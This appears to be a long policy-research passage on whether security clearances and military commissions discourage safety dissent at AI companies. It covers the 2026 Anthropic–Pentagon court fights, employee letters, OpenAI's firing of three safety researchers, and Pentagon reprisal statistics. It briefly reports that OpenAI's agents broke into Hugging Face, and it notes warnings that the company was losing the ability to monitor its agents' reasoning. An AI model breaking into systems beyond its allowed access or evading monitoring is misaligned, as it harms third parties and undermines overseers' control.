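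On 27 February, President Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Officials had previously applied that label only to foreign companies. Hegseth issued formal notices under two laws on 4 March, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban. She also blocked Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that she found the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment, denied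 it due process and failed to follow required procedures.

The government had argued that Anthropic might keep hidden access to its models after installing them, but Lin found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems. She concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them (quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*).

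Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It said the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned a different law.

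Under the ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but Anthropic isn't excluded from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor.

Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days after that filing, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court is not known to have decided yet.

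This dispute could discourage dissent at other companies even if no one there holds a clearance or a commission. Managers who saw what happened to Anthropic might ask staff to keep criticism of the Pentagon private, even though Lin ruled the retaliation illegal. The appeals court's reasoning could also make managers wary of an engineer's sincere proposal for a new limit on a military model, since the limit itself might count against the company.

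### The letter from Google and OpenAI staff

Anthropic had made its disagreement public, so employees elsewhere could respond without leaking anything. In late February, Google and OpenAI staff began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. It did not ask them to give up all military work.

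The signatories believed the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. They wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The organisers verified signatures but let people hide their names from the public, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

By the evening of Thursday 26 February, more than 160 Google employees and more than 40 OpenAI employees had signed the letter. By Monday morning, after Trump's ban and OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon, the signatories were 691 current employees of Google and 96 of OpenAI. A Korean report, *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (Kim, 2026), put the total at 957 by 4 March.

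Axios estimated that OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000. On the Monday count, about 1% of OpenAI's staff had signed, compared with about 0.35% of Alphabet's. Kevin Weil of OpenAI had been a reserve officer since the previous June, while Google had no executive in Detachment 201. If an executive's commission strongly discouraged staff from opposing military work, we might expect a smaller share of staff to have signed at OpenAI than at Alphabet.

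That comparison is too crude to rule out an effect. Many Alphabet employees do not work on AI, and OpenAI's staff had a stronger reason to sign once their own company had made a deal. No public evidence shows that the signatories worked under Weil or were thinking about his commission.

### A court brief and a resignation

More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in March he and more than 30 other employees of the two companies supported Anthropic in court.

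They signed as individuals, and the legal group Protect Democracy filed the brief for them. They argued that even the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to an extract in Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026). They also warned that the designation would harm public debate about AI.

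This was safety dissent on a military subject, from people whose employers were dealing with the same customer. The published argument relied on general knowledge of how AI systems behave. A researcher who had seen a model choose the wrong target in a classified trial would have had much stronger evidence, but she would have needed the government's permission to include it in a public brief.

Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics since November 2024, resigned in protest at the Pentagon deal. She said that lethal autonomy without human approval and surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected partly to how OpenAI had made the decision, and she did not claim to have seen a dangerous test result. Nolan does not say whether she held a security clearance.

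The employees got only part of what they asked for. OpenAI tightened its published wording on surveillance on 2 March after criticism from inside and outside the company, but it kept the contract. By May, OpenAI and Google were on the Pentagon's list of companies supplying AI to classified networks.

In 2018, protests by Google employees helped persuade the company not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Amazon and Microsoft took over that work. The organisers of the 2026 letter tried to prevent a similar takeover by getting staff at rival companies to act together, but the Pentagon still found several willing suppliers.

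### The July letter on pacing

By late July, staff were organising around the speed of AI development. *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reported that a thousand workers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter to the US government. The letter became known as "Pacing the Frontier".

Eventually 394 OpenAI employees signed the pacing letter, about four times as many as had signed the military letter by 2 March. Staff may have felt freer to discuss the pace of development than military work. But the two counts aren't equivalent, because the pacing letter's count dates from October, months after the letter appeared, while the military letter had been open for only a few days. The pacing letter also followed news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave staff a new reason for concern. And asking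 the government to regulate every company is probably less awkward for staff than opposing a contract their employer has just signed.

Some Meta employees signed the July letter while Bosworth was an Army officer, so his commission evidently didn't prevent all public dissent there, but the letter wasn't about military work. "We Will Not Be Divided" came from staff at Google and OpenAI, so it isn't evidence of how freely people at Meta or Palantir would oppose a defence project.

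### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that nobody knew where the limits were any longer.

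Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him verbally, without identifying anything he had said, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Researchers do this partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

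Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes.

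OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", including a breach more serious than the letter described. It also promised to go ahead with contracts for outside safety assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no more specific reasons.

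Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it doesn't want to publish, and the researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct favourably. But the researchers say OpenAI had not yet settled its rules for the Hugging Face investigation, which would make it hard for employees to know in advance what they could tell METR. The whistleblower laws may not help much either. California's law on advanced AI protects certain reports to officials and people inside the company, but METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

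Both sides have said publicly that the dispute was about company information, and no one has mentioned classified facts. Ordinary confidentiality rules can therefore produce much the same fear that the first hypothesis attributes to clearances. A cleared employee may be better protected in one respect, because the government must give a Pentagon contractor's employee written reasons for revoking her clearance, while Korbak says he got nothing in writing.

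### The episodes compared

| Date | Who acted | Subject | Classified facts involved? | Names public? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Model safety and exit agreements | None reported | Yes | OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause |
| June 2024 | Thirteen current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff | Model safety and the right to warn | None reported | Seven of thirteen | Bills to protect whistleblowers |
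| July 2024 | OpenAI whistleblowers, to the SEC | Nondisclosure agreements | None reported | No | Questions from senators; no known SEC action |
| February–March 2026 | At least 957 Google and OpenAI staff | Military use | None reported | Some | OpenAI revised its terms; both companies supplied the Pentagon |
| March 2026 | More than 30 Google and OpenAI staff, in court | Military use and model reliability | None reported | At least Jeff Dean | Anthropic won one case and lost the other |
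| March 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI | Military use | None reported | Yes | She resigned; OpenAI kept the contract |
| July 2026 | About a thousand staff at several companies | Pace of AI development | None reported | Unclear | OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access |
| October 2026 | Three researchers fired by OpenAI | Model safety and their dismissals | None reported; company information only | Yes | OpenAI denied retaliation |

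The order of events in the last column doesn't establish that the dissent caused them. The first case is the clearest example of cause and effect, because OpenAI abandoned its exit terms within days of Piper's article. The SEC complaint and the two 2026 letters are much harder to connect to anything a company or agency did later.

Open dissent continued as classified work grew, and far more people took part in 2026 than in 2024. Part of that increase may be because an employer can punish one critic more easily than 400. Most of the objections in the table were to published contracts, company policies or the general pace of development, which staff could discuss without a clearance.

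### Dissenters with clearances

The accounts of these eight episodes do not mention any dissenter who held a security clearance, or anyone who said that a clearance or an executive's commission had affected what they could say. Some of the hundreds of signatories may well have had clearances that went unreported, because they had no reason to list them in an open letter and reporters may not have asked.

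Even if a signer were known to hold a clearance, the signature would be weak evidence that the signer could speak freely about safety problems. A cleared OpenAI engineer, for example, could have signed the February letter because she disliked the contract, while secrecy rules kept her from reporting a fault she had seen on a classified network. She would be counted as a dissenter even though she had not given her most important warning.

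The absence of such warnings fits both hypotheses. Secrecy rules may have blocked them, or cleared staff may have got faults fixed without going public. There may also have been few serious faults to report, or few cleared safety researchers to notice them. OpenAI's first contract for classified operations dates only from February 2026.

People can sometimes disclose that they are under a restriction without revealing what it covers, as Kokotajlo did when he mentioned his confidentiality obligations. A former employee could say that her clearance prevented her from explaining a safety concern, as long as that didn't reveal a secret project. If clearances were blocking many serious warnings, somebody would probably say so eventually, but it could take years. OpenAI's exit agreements took about seven years to become public, even though hundreds of people knew about them.

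## What surveys, case counts and behavioural studies measure

Counts of public dissent leave out employees who decided to say nothing. Inspectors general publish figures on punished whistleblowers, and researchers have measured how people change their behaviour when they think someone is watching. Most of this evidence comes from government employees, defence contractors and internet users. It can show how fear stops people from speaking, but not how common that fear is among safety staff at AI companies.

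### Reprisal cases at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's Inspector General investigates complaints that officials or contractors punished someone for a protected disclosure. From April to September 2025, the office closed nine such investigations and found reprisal in one, according to DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). It also closed four investigations of officers accused of restricting service members' contact with Congress or an inspector general, and upheld the complaint in two. Counting misconduct cases against senior officials, the office completed 16 investigations in that period and 15 in the next six months, according to DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026).

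The reprisal figures cover closed investigations, not complaints received, so they don't show what share of complainants succeed. The office's hotline total doesn't show this either, because it includes allegations of every kind of wrongdoing from civilians, contractors and service members. Air Force Times' *Pentagon recovered millions from contractors using tip line, report shows* (2022) put that total at more than 8,000 allegations in six months.

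Inspectors general in the military services and defence agencies, rather than DoD OIG, conduct most whistleblower investigations. In one earlier reporting period, DoD OIG released three whistleblower and restriction investigations of its own and oversaw another 138. In the 2021 fiscal year it closed 12 military and contractor reprisal investigations and reviewed 857 cases, according to Whistleblower Network News' *DoD OIG Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Data*. It closed 11 more in a mixed category that included complaints under Presidential Policy Directive 19, which protects people with access to classified information. The published total doesn't separate those complaints, which are the most relevant to clearance holders, from the rest.

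A finding of reprisal in one of nine cases could mean that most complaints are mistaken, since someone who reports a problem and later gets a bad evaluation may sincerely but wrongly connect the two. But with so few cases, one more finding would have doubled the rate.

Settlements also lower the rate, because a complainant who accepts one never gets a formal finding. The office began offering mediation in late 2017, starting with contractor employees. Federal News Network's *New tactics by DoD inspector general mean more whistleblower cases resolved* reported 82 cases resolved that way, most of them brought by contractor employees. Some of those complaints may have been strong.

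Investigators may also have missed reprisals. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2017) found that the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General missed its deadlines in more than 83% of the civilian and contractor investigations it closed in fiscal years 2013 to 2015. In a random sample of 178 investigations closed in 2015, GAO found that the office often skipped its own steps for keeping investigations independent and thorough, according to Constantine Cannon's *GAO Critiques DOD OIG Process for Investigating Whistleblower Retaliation*. The records were also unreliable. POGO's *Letter to Pentagon Watchdog To Address Internal Misconduct* cites a GAO finding that 43% of the military cases coded "fully investigated" in fiscal year 2013 had not been. These problems are about a decade old, and the office may have fixed many of them.

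The low rate is therefore weak evidence of how often contractors retaliate. It could still discourage complaints, because an engineer who hears that one case in nine succeeded may expect to lose even with good evidence.

### How the proven reprisals happened

Investigators found reprisal in too few cases to show how common it is, but those cases show how it can happen. DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024) found that an official at the Navy Cyber Warfare Development Group in Maryland recommended, in reprisal, revoking a complainant's eligibility for classified information. Whistleblowing can therefore put a person's clearance at risk, at least in a military unit.

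In two contractor cases, the pressure to remove a worker came from outside the worker's own company. Honeywell told a subcontractor to remove a security guard who had reported neglected duties and falsified time records, among other things. DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services, LLC, Crane, Indiana* (2026) found that a government employee had directed Goldbelt to take a worker off a government contract. An AI company that wanted to keep a classified contract could face a similar request to remove an engineer, even if her own managers had welcomed her warning.

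Reserve officers can face reprisals too. DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2025) upheld a reprisal complaint about an Army Reserve colonel's removal from duties at an Army War College seminar after the colonel contacted members of Congress. The executives in Detachment 201 have less to lose from such treatment because their main careers are outside the Army.

In one of the 2025 restriction cases, investigators found that an Air Force colonel's words would have deterred a reasonable service member from continuing to contact Congress, and that his rank and dismissive manner made this more likely. The complainant was an Army major, who had to take a colonel's military authority seriously. An engineer has no such duty to a technology chief who is a lieutenant colonel, but a dismissive response from the chief might deter the engineer in a similar way.

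### Complaints and surveys elsewhere in government

Retaliation complaints have risen at some civilian agencies. The Energy Department's inspector general opened nine times as many retaliation cases in the first year of President Trump's second term as in President Biden's last year, according to NOTUS's *Inspectors General Are Seeing More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under Trump*. At the Environmental Protection Agency, referrals of hotline calls about retaliation rose from 9 in fiscal year 2024 to 58 in fiscal year 2025.

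The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so some of its complainants may hold clearances, but the count doesn't list them separately. The rise in complaints could mean more retaliation, more employees willing to complain about it, or more disputes of every kind during large staff cuts. Complaints could also fall as fear grows, if employees stop trusting the inspector general.

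Surveys can reach people who never complained. In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed about 42,000 federal employees, whose appeals it hears. Among those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing, about a third said they had experienced reprisal or threats of it. That is far higher than the Inspector General's one in nine, but the Inspector General counts only what investigators could prove, while the survey recorded what employees perceived.

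In the government's annual employee survey during the 2010s, about six in ten staff typically said they could disclose a suspected violation of law without fear of reprisal. The government cancelled the 2025 survey, so there is no figure for the year the Army formed Detachment 201.

Both surveys covered federal employees, who have stronger job protection than most technology workers, and neither was designed to compare people with and without clearances.

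### Self-censorship after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how extensively the NSA monitored internet traffic. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney used Wikipedia traffic to test whether the news made people avoid lawful reading. A "chilling effect" is self-censorship in which people give up something lawful because they fear the consequences.

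Penney chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He asked 415 people recruited online how sensitive each subject was, for example whether they would delete their browser history after reading about it. He then analysed the articles' roughly 81 million page views, counted monthly from January 2012 to August 2014. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) describes his method, which fits one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after. The gap between the two lines at the time of the leaks measures the immediate change in page views.

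*Chilling Effects* (Citizen Lab, 2016) found that traffic fell by more than 30%, and fell further for the subjects that people had rated most sensitive, as we would expect if fear of surveillance were the cause. An earlier Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, using a similar approach on Google searches, found a fall of only 5%. The two studies used different search terms and data, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

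The Signpost pointed out that Penney counted only visits from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift was gradual, so it would change the slope of the trend lines more than cause a sudden drop. Penney also ran the analysis on Wikipedia as a whole to check for a general decline. News events are a more serious problem because he had only 32 monthly data points. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew readers to articles about terrorism, and some of the later fall in visits may have been those readers losing interest.

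Penney's result supports one part of the first hypothesis, that people who fear surveillance may avoid more than the law forbids. A cleared engineer might similarly avoid discussing unclassified faults. But a reader loses almost nothing by skipping an article, while an engineer who says nothing about a dangerous model may feel responsible for what happens. She has also been trained on what she may disclose, which could make her less cautious than a Wikipedia reader who knew about surveillance only from the news.

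### What staff know about reporting channels

Ratings of AI companies' whistleblowing policies don't show whether employees know about the reporting channels or trust them. A company could score ten out of ten on the Future of Life Institute's index even if its engineers had never heard of its policy.

OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, and what they did afterwards gives a little evidence about behaviour. More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, but AIWI counted only five who had publicly confirmed their release. Although most of the others may have had no reason to mention it, the small number is a reason not to assume that people will speak up as soon as a restriction ends.

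A useful staff survey would ask employees whether they could name a channel outside their own management, had ever held back a concern, and had a security clearance. The answers would depend partly on who sent out the survey. The company could reach nearly everyone, but worried employees might not believe their replies were anonymous. A whistleblower support group might earn more trust but would mostly reach people already unhappy. The results would be hard to interpret if the survey reported only the number of replies, and not the response rate or how it found people.

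### The September 2025 conflict-of-interest audit

DoD OIG's *Audit of Reviews by Ethics Officials for Conflicts of Interest* (2025) examined how the Pentagon screened senior officials' finances. Auditors collected every report of a securities purchase, sale or exchange that 950 officials filed between January 2022 and July 2023, and compared the 57,461 transactions with a list of the department's 100 largest contractors. They found that 349 officials had an interest in at least one of those companies.

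Ethics officials found no conflict for 337 of the 349, usually because the person had no duties involving the company or owned less than $15,000 of its stock. They identified potential conflicts for the other 12, who resolved them by selling the investment, staying out of related decisions or resigning from an outside position. The auditors judged that the ethics officials had acted appropriately.

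The auditors asked the ethics officials for their reasons and reviewed the answers, but "did not independently determine" whether a conflict existed. The audit is good evidence that the Pentagon had a working process for public disclosures, but weaker evidence that the process caught every conflict. To test that, the auditors could have had separate lawyers assess a sample of the same cases without seeing the original decisions.

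The audit can't show how well the Army screens Detachment 201. Its data end almost two years before the first four executives took their oaths. Among military officers, it covered only brigadier generals and above, while the executives are lieutenant colonels who file confidential forms. It also started from trades, so an executive who held a large block of company stock without trading it wouldn't have appeared in it, whatever his rank.

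The audit also dealt mostly with investments, whereas the executives' main conflict is often their job. In one example, a prospective senior Army official had to resign from a top contractor before taking office and then sell their financial interest in it. Detachment 201's members can keep both their jobs and their financial interests. Another official, whose spouse worked for a contractor, had staff redirect anything involving that company to another office. The Army could do the same for its executives, but even a perfect screen would protect only the Army's decisions and would do nothing to protect an engineer's willingness to speak up at Meta or Palantir.

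### A study that could measure the effect

A researcher could measure the effect of clearances by counting the concerns that cleared and uncleared safety staff raised at one company before and after classified work began. At OpenAI, the starting point could be the contract of February 2026. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Safety staff | Concerns per 100 people, year before | Concerns per 100 people, year after | Change |
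|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared after the contract | 60 | 42 | −18 |
| Never cleared | 60 | 54 | −6 |

Something that affected everyone, such as a new launch process, could explain the fall of six among uncleared staff. The further fall of 12 among cleared staff would be the estimated effect of clearances, if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

If cleared staff raise fewer concerns than their colleagues, the clearance may not be the cause, because people who volunteer for military work may already be less critical of it. Employees who have applied for a clearance and are still waiting would be a better comparison group, since they volunteered too. Cleared staff might also raise fewer concerns because their new project has fewer faults. To check this, the company could plant the same known fault in test results on its ordinary and classified networks, then record who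 reported it and whether anyone fixed it. The record should include fixes because the second hypothesis predicts that cleared staff will solve problems without going public.

Researchers would need a different test to measure the effect of a commission, since few AI companies have an executive in the Reserve. They could give engineers a written scenario about a faulty military model and ask how likely they would be to object. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, would read that the executive in charge was a reserve officer. People don't always do what they predict, but comparing the two groups would separate the effect of the commission from the effects of the executive's speeches and the company's contracts.

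The main obstacle to the clearance study is getting access to records of internal concerns. Companies own these records and have little reason to share evidence that regulators or opponents in a lawsuit could use. Concerns about classified work would be recorded in separate systems, so anyone counting them would need a clearance, access to each contract, and probably government approval to publish the totals.

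The number of concerns may also be too small to show an effect. If 15 cleared researchers normally raised two concerns each a year, chance could easily move their total of 30 up or down by five or six. If having a clearance led them to raise a fifth fewer concerns, the total would fall by six, which a single year's data couldn't reliably distinguish from chance. Combining data from several companies would help, but each would have to record concerns in the same way and let an outsider see how many its staff had raised.
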